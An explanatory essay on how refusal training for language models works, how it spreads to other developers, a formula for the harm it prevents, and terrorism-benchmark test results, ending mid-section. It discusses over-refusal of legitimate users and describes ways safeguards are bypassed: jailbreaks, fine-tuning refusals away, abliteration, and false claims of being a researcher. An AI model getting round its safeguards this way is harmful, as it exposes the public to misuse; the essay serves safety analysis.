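# Does spreading refusal training to other AI developers reduce catastrophic risk or mainly everyday misuse?

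## Refusal training and how it spreads between AI developers

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It comes after the main training run, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up nearly all of its knowledge. After that run, the model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, on much less material, until it answers questions usefully and declines some of them.

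The companies that developed the main refusal training techniques published them, and other developers have since adopted them, including some that spend little on safety and some that release their models for anyone to download. This spread is usually called diffusion. Its benefit depends on whom the refusals stop. Refusals clearly hinder a lazy blackmailer, but researchers disagree about whether they hinder someone determined to build a biological weapon.

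### From examples to refusals

Refusal training starts with people writing harmful requests and the answers a good model would give, typically a short refusal, perhaps with a reason or an offer of safer help. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes large numbers of workers at the big AI companies who teach models when and how to refuse. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that those answers become more probable. The examples also have to include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. Otherwise the model tends to refuse harmless requests that contain words like "kill".

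Nobody can write an example for every situation, so the next step uses ratings. The model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such picks the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The fit assumes that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

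If a refusal scores 2 and a compliant answer scores 0, the formula gives the refusal an 88% chance of winning the comparison.

Then comes optimisation. The developer trains the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In symbols, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage began, and β sets how much drift costs. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic both published versions of it for chat assistants in 2022, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still describe it as the principal way of fine-tuning models.

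Two later methods made it cheaper. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a list of written principles, and a model also does the rating for harmfulness that people did before. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, drops the reward model. It takes pairs of answers, a preferred one w and a rejected one l, and trains the model directly to minimise

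−log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the rating formula. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability, relative to where it started, faster than the rejected one does. A small team with a file of paired answers can run this on modest hardware, which matters a good deal for diffusion.

All of these methods depend on the quality of the ratings. Bengio and colleagues call positive human feedback a flawed proxy for good behaviour, and if raters prefer firm refusals, the model will refuse too much. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, and train models to resist them, but people keep finding new ones.

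### What the training leaves in place

Refusal training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge intact. The formulas above suggest this, since the penalty term keeps the model close to its earlier version and neither formula rewards forgetting.

Better evidence comes from how easily refusals can be removed. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the safety-trained model to write those examples. A handful of examples can't teach a model virology, so if detailed answers return after so little training, the model already had the knowledge. Tse and colleagues use "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability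 between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and they cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

Removing knowledge takes a different technique, usually applied earlier in development. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text for its gpt-oss models before the main training run. Attackers can't recover knowledge a model never learned, although they can still paste the missing information into the prompt. Developers often use this filtering alongside refusal training, and people discussing "safety-trained" models tend not to distinguish the two, but a developer can copy either without the other.

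### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a developer must rely on refusals to prevent misuse depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor and limit requests or cut off a user. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and alter it. The developer can't see how people use these copies and can't recall them. Most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

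A company that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model itself. A separate classifier can screen requests and answers, staff can watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and the company can ban users. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so it is copied along with the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, states that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that OpenAI would have no means of revoking access. It adds that businesses building on the models may need to add their own version of the protections that OpenAI runs around its hosted products.

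Refusal training is the only protection familiar from hosted chatbots that comes with a downloaded model, which explains why it gets so much attention in arguments about open-weight models. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after weights are public. This slightly overstates the case, because by their own account data filtering also lasts, and lasts longer.

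In practice, the two kinds of access overlap. Any company can host an open-weight model and put filters around it. Some providers let customers fine-tune the models they host, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override refusals in hosted models too.

### How it reaches other developers

Refusal training spreads most obviously through published methods. All three of the techniques above were in print by the end of 2023, and researchers still build on them. *DOG-DPO* (2026) adapts direct preference optimisation to safety training. Among open-weight releases, the most direct example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had taught to refuse through deliberative alignment. In this method, which OpenAI had described publicly in December 2024, a model learns the text of the safety rules and reasons about them before it answers.

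Developers who have the method don't always use it for refusals, though. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six fully open models from a university group in Abu Dhabi. The group ran a round of preference optimisation on two of the smaller models to stop them getting stuck in repetitive loops, using paired answers, the same kind of data that refusal training uses. Its largest model went through reinforcement learning in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The list doesn't name refusing harmful requests, yet the model scored 0.976 out of 1 on the group's tests of overtly harmful requests. It presumably learned to refuse from the demonstrations or the training text.

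A second and easier way for refusal training to spread is through ready-made data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released two large safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, in 2024. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a filter model from the software company ServiceNow, reports that WildJailbreak contains over 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and uses both datasets as tests. WildJailbreak has four kinds of request: plain harmful ones, disguised harmful ones, and harmless counterparts of each. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes how the prompts were made. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 harmful prompts across 13 categories of risk, and another 50,050 that look dangerous but aren't. The dataset's makers then disguised the harmful ones by combining two to seven jailbreak tactics that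 real users had tried.

A developer with no safety team can download all this and skip the first step of the process. But *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) finds that many of the safe answers in public datasets follow one template, an apology followed by "I can't". A model trained on them could learn the apology better than the reasons for refusing.

Filter models spread in the same way. A filter model, or guard, reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A developer can put one around a hosted model as a system-level safeguard, or use one in place of human raters during refusal training. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes several guards built by fine-tuning open weights, including WildGuard, based on a model from the French company Mistral, and ShieldGemma, based on Google's Gemma 2. WildGuard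 judges whether a prompt is malicious, whether the answer is unsafe and whether the model refused, which is close to what a human rater does. Guards also rely on shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, all labeled "unharmful". Guards trained on data of that sort were more sensitive to refusal wording than guards trained on more varied data, so a developer who uses one as a rater may be rewarding refusal wording rather than safe answers.

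Some developers do no refusal training themselves but inherit it by starting from another developer's safety-trained weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model, one of which it made by further training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to refuse. Anyone who adapts gpt-oss for drafting contracts similarly inherits OpenAI's safety work. Tse and colleagues stress that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals. That is a risk for DeepSeek's model, because its extra training was all about reasoning.

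The last route is training on the outputs of safer models. If a well-behaved model writes the training examples, they reflect its way of refusing. Aegis2, a dataset for training guard models, contains 5,200 safe responses generated with Google's Gemma-2-27B, among them flat refusals, explanations of the possible harm, and offers of other help. The same thing may have happened on a far larger scale with K2-Horizon, whose main training runs used about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of model-generated text. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that this text included refusals.

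It's hard to say how much each route contributes. According to the Institute of Foundation Models, open releases disclose the pipelines behind training data less often than any other part of development, and Bengio and colleagues find that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Refusals can still be measured, and in the institute's tests of models acting as agents, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from Chinese companies, each fully refused more than half of the openly malicious tasks.

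### Three classes of harm and two claims

Everyday misuse covers frequent harms that are each limited in scale, such as fraud, harassment, sexual images made without consent, and advice on self-harm. Bengio and colleagues regard scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common they are.

Conventional violence, meaning attacks with vehicles, firearms or explosives, can kill many people without reaching the scale of a catastrophe. WXXI News notes that people have already used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, despite their guardrails.

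Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass casualties or damage a whole society, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Requests that could enable it can be hard to recognise because many are dual-use. A question about the weak points in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack could come from a terrorist or from the official who has to fix them. Refusal training works best on requests that look harmful, so a careful attacker has a strong incentive to make requests look harmless.

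One claim is that spreading refusal training to more developers lowers the chance of catastrophe, because each developer whose models refuse leaves would-be attackers one fewer place to get help, and some will lack the patience or skill to find it elsewhere. The opposing claim is that it reduces almost only everyday misuse, because the people capable of a catastrophe will keep trying after a refusal and spend time, money or skill to get help. On this view, a refusal only delays them, since they can reword the request, switch models, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

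Bengio and colleagues give some support to each side. They write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. The answer then depends on how often each description fits the people who might attempt a catastrophe. Conventional violence complicates both claims, since its perpetrators range from impulsive to meticulous.

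The claims aren't strict opposites either. Even a very small cut in the chance of an event that kills millions could outweigh a large cut in fraud. So the second claim holds only if refusals have almost no effect on catastrophic risk, not just if they stop fewer bioterrorists than scammers.

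## Setting up an estimate of the harm prevented

Telling whether refusals have almost no effect on catastrophic risk or a small one requires an estimate. The estimate compares two worlds. In the first, a developer trains its model to refuse before releasing it. In the second, the developer skips that training and everything else stays the same, including the model's knowledge, release date and competitors. The harm prevented is the harm in the second world minus the harm in the first.

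Most harm cancels out in this subtraction. Only people who would succeed with this model's help and fail without it change the total. If a fraudster gets a refusal and then cheats the same victim using another chatbot, the fraud happens in both worlds, so the refusal prevented nothing. A poisoning planned entirely from library books also happens in both, and an attack that would fail even with all the help the attacker asked for fails in both.

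### Marginal risk

In the debate over open-weight models, this way of counting is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the amount by which an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. Its method has six steps. The analyst names a threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds, considers how defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

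Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that the six might still be right, but that none could show an added risk by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed two threats in full. They judged the marginal risk from finding software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for this for years before language models, and defenders used the same tools. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. They considered the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person.

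By the same reasoning, refusal training can't prevent more harm than the untrained model would add. It may prevent far less, even when that amount is large. Kapoor and colleagues also note that people easily get round the guardrails on open image models, so the usual safeguard prevents little of the harm, although there is a great deal to prevent.

### Objections to counting on the margin

The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline such as 2023 technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the later baseline, every new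 model can look safe while the total risk climbs. If each of ten releases adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance by a full percentage point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using the later baseline for open-weight models in particular, calling it a "slippery slope".

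At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to the competitor baseline in them, explicitly or implicitly (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Under such a policy, a company could weaken its own protections once a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it, and they worry that the least careful company would end up setting the standard for everyone.

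They offer an analogy from liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can point out that the worker would have fallen ill even without working in that owner's mine, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral version of this objection, that nobody excuses a careless virus laboratory because another is equally careless. The post originally suggested that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter showed that it can be much smaller. If three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making the first such system safe, the overall chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it is still about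 86%, so the third appears to add under three points despite being as reckless as the others.

These are good reasons not to treat a small marginal risk as permission, but a developer still needs the subtraction to know what its refusal training will achieve. They do suggest doing it twice, once for a single developer and once for all the developers that might adopt the training. If five developers offer equally useful models and an attacker needs only one of them, training at a single developer may prevent almost nothing, while training at all five may prevent a lot. Google DeepMind makes a similar point in its safety framework, quoted by Williams and colleagues, that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Someone deciding whether to promote the spread of refusal training needs the figure for all potential adopters, and a developer deciding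 about its own model needs the smaller, single-developer figure.

Either figure also needs a date. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm an open-weight model will cause, because people keep modifying it afterwards. They add that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models.

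### The formula

For each group of users, the estimate is a product of five numbers:

Harm prevented = N × r × s × u × L

- N is the number of harmful attempts in a year for which someone turns to this model.
- r is the chance that the training produces a refusal.
- s is the chance that a refused user finds no equivalent help elsewhere.
- u is the uplift, the amount by which the model's help raises an attempt's chance of success.
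- L is the loss when an attempt succeeds.

The product comes straight from the two worlds. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model's help, so that it succeeds with chance p + u with it. If the developer skips refusal training, everyone gets help and the expected loss is

N × (p + u) × L

If the developer does the training, a fraction r × s of the attempters lose the help for good and fall back to p, while the others keep p + u. The expected loss becomes

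N × [ (1 − r × s) × (p + u) + r × s × p ] × L

Subtracting this from the first expression cancels p and leaves N × r × s × u × L. This helps because p is also hard to estimate.

The formula compares a world with the refusal training to one without it, so r includes only the refusals that the training adds. Some models pick up refusals from their training text, as K2-Horizon probably did, and these don't count toward r because they happen in both worlds. r also has to cover the whole attempt, not just the first request. If a model has an independent 80% chance of refusing each rewording, it will refuse ten in a row only about 11% of the time. In practice the rewordings won't be independent, but r will still be much lower for someone who keeps trying than for someone who gives up early.

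### A worked example

Every input in this table is invented to show how the arithmetic works, and none is an estimate of a real quantity.

| | Fraud | Mass-casualty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| r, chance of refusal | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| s, chance of no equivalent help | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| u, uplift | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| L, loss per success | $1,000 | $1 trillion |
| Harm the untrained model adds (N × u × L) | $10 million | $10 billion |
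| Share of it prevented (r × s) | 40% | 0.6% |
| Harm prevented per year | $4 million | $60 million |

Refusal training removes 40% of the harm that the model would add through fraud and 0.6% of the harm it would add through mass-casualty attempts. The second reduction prevents fifteen times as much harm because the 0.6% applies to a far larger total. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the percentages that the training mainly reduces harm from fraud.

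Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that analysts express changes in risk in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The 40% is a share of the harm that the model adds, not of all fraud. If these fraudsters would succeed 2% of the time without any model, they would take $30 million in total with help from a model that lacks refusal training, and the same $4 million would be only 13% of that. Both percentages are accurate, so an estimate needs to state what its percentage is a share of.

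The proportional figure is still useful for a different decision because it shows how much harm remains. In the example, $9.94 billion of expected mass-casualty harm remains after the training. Another safeguard that removed 5% of the original total would prevent $500 million of harm, more than eight times what the training prevents. Refusal training can therefore be worth doing for its effect on catastrophic risk even if it provides only weak protection.

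### How much depends on s

If s for mass-casualty attempts is 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the harm prevented falls from $60 million to $1.5 million, which is less than the benefit from preventing fraud. The two benefits are equal when s is about 0.0013, so refusal training prevents more harm from catastrophe than from fraud only if more than about one in 750 refused mass-casualty attackers finds no equivalent help.

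Nobody has measured s for people planning mass murder, and direct observation wouldn't settle it. With ten attempts a year and r at 0.3, the model refuses three attackers a year. One of them would lack an alternative about once every 17 years if s is 0.02, and about once every 670 years if s is 0.0005. A decade of perfect records couldn't reliably distinguish these two values, though the answer reverses depending on which is correct.

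Uncertainty about s, however, favours the view that the training mainly reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose someone thinks 0.0005 is much more likely but gives 0.02 some chance. The expected harm prevented depends on the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, and a 5% chance that s is 0.02 is enough to push that average above 0.0013. On these inputs, someone would have to be about 96% sure of the low figure to claim that the training mainly reduces fraud.

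This kind of argument deserves some suspicion, because a trillion dollars multiplied by even a small number is a large sum. A tenfold error in u, L or s changes the result by the same amount, and all three are guesses for this group. Koessler and colleagues note more generally that the risks of rare, extreme events are hard to estimate, and that AI has few past incidents to draw on, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement. They recommend using such estimates to inform decisions, not to dictate them. It is more honest here to give a range, along with the value at which the conclusion changes, than a single figure.

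### Where the inputs could come from

Developers' public documents don't supply the inputs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve AI companies, finds that none publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it identifies, and that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios.

Outside researchers have started to estimate these numbers from historical evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with a detailed scenario, estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cybercrime, with a separate risk model for each combination of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against small firms. It divides cases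 into groups as the formula does, but much more finely.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, gives the most complete treatment of safeguards themselves. It models safeguards in terms of time rather than as a yes-or-no refusal. The method needs a curve giving a person's chance of success for each amount of time spent, a distribution of how much time people are willing to spend, and tests in which hired attackers measure how long it takes to get round the safeguards.

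Suppose a man is willing to spend 100 hours on an attack, which would give him a 3% chance of success with an unrestricted assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes him 40 hours, the remaining 60 give him a 1% chance. A simple count would record this as a failed safeguard because he got his answers, but the safeguards cut his chance of success by two-thirds. If he would have had no chance without the assistant, r × s in the formula is about 0.67.

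Clymer and colleagues wrote their method for hosted assistants, whose developers can ban accounts and patch weaknesses. They also limit it to novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Both limits matter when refusal training spreads to other developers. On a downloaded model, getting past refusals may take only one search for a stripped model, a copy from which someone else has already removed them, and the calculation excludes organised groups with money. The method also estimates how much risk a safeguarded assistant adds compared with having no such assistant, whereas the harm prevented is the difference between the assistant with safeguards and the assistant without them.

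### Can fraud and mass death share a unit?

The two groups in the example can be compared only because both are measured in dollars. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of quantitative risk estimates, because an organisation can divide its safety effort consistently between cyber and biological risks if it measures both in the same unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage.

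*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies this conversion to a real concern. In its hypothetical scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The report estimates that the change would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, and equates this to roughly 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year. At that rate of $12 million per death, the invented $1 trillion loss above would represent about 83,000 deaths.

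Putting a price on a life is contentious, and losses from fraud are also hard to value. A stolen $1,000 passes to the thief, so the loss to society is less than $1,000 unless the victim's distress counts for more than the money. The harms from harassment and intimate images have no market price. Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

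People also disagree over whether one disaster that kills 10,000 people is only as bad as 10,000 separate deaths. Regulators often treat it as worse. The Dutch nuclear rule, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, cuts the acceptable probability a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold. Across the industries and countries they cite, regulators' acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. An analyst who took the Dutch approach would give the mass-casualty column still more weight.

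A sensible compromise is to report deaths, money and unpriced harms separately, then convert them to a single unit and state the exchange rate. If the ranking of the two groups is the same at every reasonable exchange rate, the dispute over the price of a life doesn't matter. In the example the ranking mostly holds, since the mass-casualty benefit stays larger unless its $1 trillion loss shrinks by a factor of fifteen. Changes in s much larger than fifteenfold are entirely plausible.

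### Common mistakes

The most common error is to count refusals as harm prevented. In the fraud column, the model refuses 800,000 attempts, but half of those fraudsters find help elsewhere and most of the others would have failed anyway. The training therefore prevents 4,000 successful frauds, one for every 200 refusals. A large fall in the compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers) is evidence about r but not about the other four numbers.

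Averaging over all users distorts the estimate even more. If we pool the two groups in the table, the average attempter has an r of about 0.8, an s of about 0.5, a u of about 0.01 and a loss of about $10 million. Ten people account for the high average loss. Multiplying these averages makes refusal training appear to prevent $40 billion of harm a year, but the true total for the two groups is $64 million. The pooled figure is about 600 times too high because pooling amounts to assuming that mass murderers give up as easily as fraudsters.

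The same problem can occur within a group. Suppose nine of the ten would-be mass killers can always find other help, and the tenth has an s of 0.2, so the group's average s is 0.02. If the model's help makes a difference only to the tenth, then his u is 0.01 and the training prevents $600 million. If it makes a difference only to the other nine, the training prevents nothing. The averages are the same in both cases, so multiplying them gives $60 million each time, which is wrong.

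The formula also leaves out legitimate users who get refused. Their loss is M × f × c, where M is the number of legitimate requests, f the share that the training causes the model to refuse and c the cost of each refusal to the user. With another set of invented numbers, 100 million requests, 1% of them refused and a cost of $5 each, the loss is $5 million a year, which is more than the whole benefit against fraud. These users can go elsewhere too, which keeps c low for most of them but not all. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. In biology and computer security, the refused user may be developing a vaccine or repairing a hospital's network, and then the refusal weakens defences against the same catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

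## Testing how refusal training changes a model's answers

The chance that the training produces a refusal, r, is the easiest of the estimate's five inputs to measure, because anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and count the refusals. Testers choose the requests, often repeat them with different stated purposes, grade the answers, and compare the results with those from a version of the same model without its refusals. How they do each step can change the result by tens of percentage points.

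The earliest tests measured toxic language. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a model it had trained on human ratings, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. Without those instructions, InstructGPT was no better. A year later Meta reported that its largest Llama 2 model wrote toxic text in response to about a quarter of test prompts before its chat training, and almost none afterwards. We can learn little about misuse from these results, because someone planning an attack wants information, which a model can provide in polite language.

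### Choosing the requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, built a test around the information terrorists look for. Its July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), describes the pilot. The organisation listed 151 ways terrorists could use AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them, collecting almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. In October the organisation ran a larger second edition with 627 requests. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that this edition tested 162 models and ranked 134.

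The pilot's models fully refused 57% of requests, but that average depends heavily on the mix of topics. They refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. A test that covered only explosives would have made the same models look much safer.

The likely explanation is that developers train refusals on the dangers they think of first, and Tech Against Terrorism recommends extending the training beyond the most recognisable threats. Chemical weapons don't fit this explanation well, because they are among the most recognisable threats. Perhaps questions about improvised chemical weapons resemble questions about ordinary household chemistry.

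The same unevenness appeared a year earlier, in September 2025, when the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that the models produced Holocaust denial in about 14% of cases. They gave dangerous content on home-made guns and silencers 68% of the time, and specific details 44% of the time when asked about the locations of synagogues and nearby gun shops. Those locations are public, so the request looks little like the obviously harmful examples that developers train on. The League's overall scores, out of 100, ranged from 57 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

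### Varying the stated purpose

Testers measure how much a model relies on what users say about themselves by changing the reason given for a request but not its technical content. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the pilot's testers changed the stated purpose from a harmful one to research.

The October run repeated the comparison with more models. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes three rounds of just over 200 requests each. The user openly declared terrorist intent in one round, made the request as part of a clandestine operation in another, and claimed without proof to be a safety researcher in the third. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the self-declared terrorist got a usable answer just under 2% of the time and the self-declared researcher 16.9% of the time, 8.9 times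 as often.

The figures of 17% in July and 2% in October don't show that models improved, because the organisation had changed the requests and the list of models, and the press reports describe what it counted in different terms. Comparisons within each run are much more reliable, because only the stated purpose varies.

Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, says a model that refuses the terrorist and answers the researcher "has been made polite." This is a little unfair, because people also consider stated purposes. A librarian would help a chemistry student and worry about a customer who announced a plan to poison someone. But a librarian can also ask for a student card, while a model has only the text of the conversation. Refusal training can teach the model to answer both users, refuse both, or rely on whatever purpose they state. A company that hosts a model can also check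 identities before allowing sensitive answers, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

So r differs sharply between people who reveal what they intend and people who don't. Some would-be attackers do reveal it, because they are impulsive or very young, or treat the chatbot as a confidant. Someone who has planned for months and fears arrest is much less likely to do so.

### Grading the answers

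The simplest grading scheme labels each response as refused or answered, which misses responses that do some of both. The pilot's testers called a response hedged compliance if it opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. These made up 15% of all responses, the largest category apart from full refusals. A grader that looked only for an apology at the start would have put the refusal rate at 72% instead of 57%. There is a real risk of this error when models do the grading, because some guard models are very sensitive to refusal wording.

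Some answers do the opposite and comply without helping. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32% of the pilot's queries produced usable information, while 43% of responses weren't full refusals. Roughly a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals therefore contained nothing of use. The testers counted only help that went beyond what a web search easily finds, so the 32% figure reflects uplift as well as refusal.

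Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) argue in *XGUARD* that safe-or-unsafe labels don't show how serious an answer is. An essay that repeats extremist slogans gets the same "unsafe" label as working instructions for violence. Their benchmark grades severity across 3,840 prompts, many drawn from news and social media. Tech Against Terrorism also weights its 100-point score by the severity of the subject, so a model loses more points for an unsafe answer about a biological toxin than for one about a minor topic.

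The October headline that three in five models failed comes from a strict rule on top of that score. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed, 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally.

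A rule that fails a model for one slip in 627 requests is very sensitive to the length of the test. If every request counted, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping on each would have about a 47% chance of failing, and about a 71% chance with twice as many requests. On average, the models usually don't help terrorists, at least when the user admits to being one, even though three in five failed the test. The strict rule is still useful because a single complete answer could be the one an attacker needs. LBC also reports that 41 models gave four or more usable answers, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had declared terrorist intent.

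The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, grades how detailed a model's answers are as well as whether it complies. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote a rubric for each question and measured how many of the relevant terms appeared in the answer. On cyber requests, the most effective public jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to make answers less detailed, which a tester who checked only whether the model complied would have missed. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer counts the same as a correct one.

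### Comparing with a stripped model

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how much refusal training changed a model's answers, because the model might refuse for other reasons or lack the knowledge to answer. Testers therefore put the same questions to a copy of the model with its refusal behavior removed. Most of these copies are made by abliteration, which means finding and canceling the pattern in the weights that produces refusals.

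Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 in the October run, and an abliterated copy scored about 3. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99, and its abliterated copy gave detailed help with requests that the original had refused. All 13 stripped models in the October run failed. The two in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

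In these tests, r is roughly the share of harmful requests a stripped model answers minus the share the intact model answers. The pilot's averages give about 0.7 to 0.8 for a user who admits to a harmful purpose and about 0.5 to 0.6 for one who claims to be a researcher. If stripped models would also answer nearly everything in the October run, its figures give about 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. Estimates of r for a self-declared researcher therefore range from about 0.5 to 0.83 across two tests that the same organisation ran three months apart.

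All these figures probably overstate what refusal training adds, because abliteration also removes refusals that a model picked up elsewhere, as K2-Horizon probably did. But abliteration can also damage a model's other abilities, so that it answers less well than an undamaged model without refusals would. Nobody has published the cleaner experiment, in which a developer trains two copies of a large current model, one with refusal data and one without, and runs the same test on both.

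To judge the effect of spreading refusal training, comparing developers matters as much as comparing models with their stripped copies. In the pilot, Falcon3 and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Apart from the stripped copies, the two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. CBS News reports that open-weight models scored similarly to closed ones in October, while ENTER.CO says that closed models did better on average. Both can be true if the gap is small. A developer that releases its weights can evidently train refusals about as strong as those of many hosted models, as long as nobody removes them.

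Cost doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to checking the result. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation can run the benchmark for $500.

### Overt requests and dual-use requests

The clearest evidence of which requests one widely adopted model refuses comes from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results reflect the model itself and not any filters that Z.ai puts around its hosted version.

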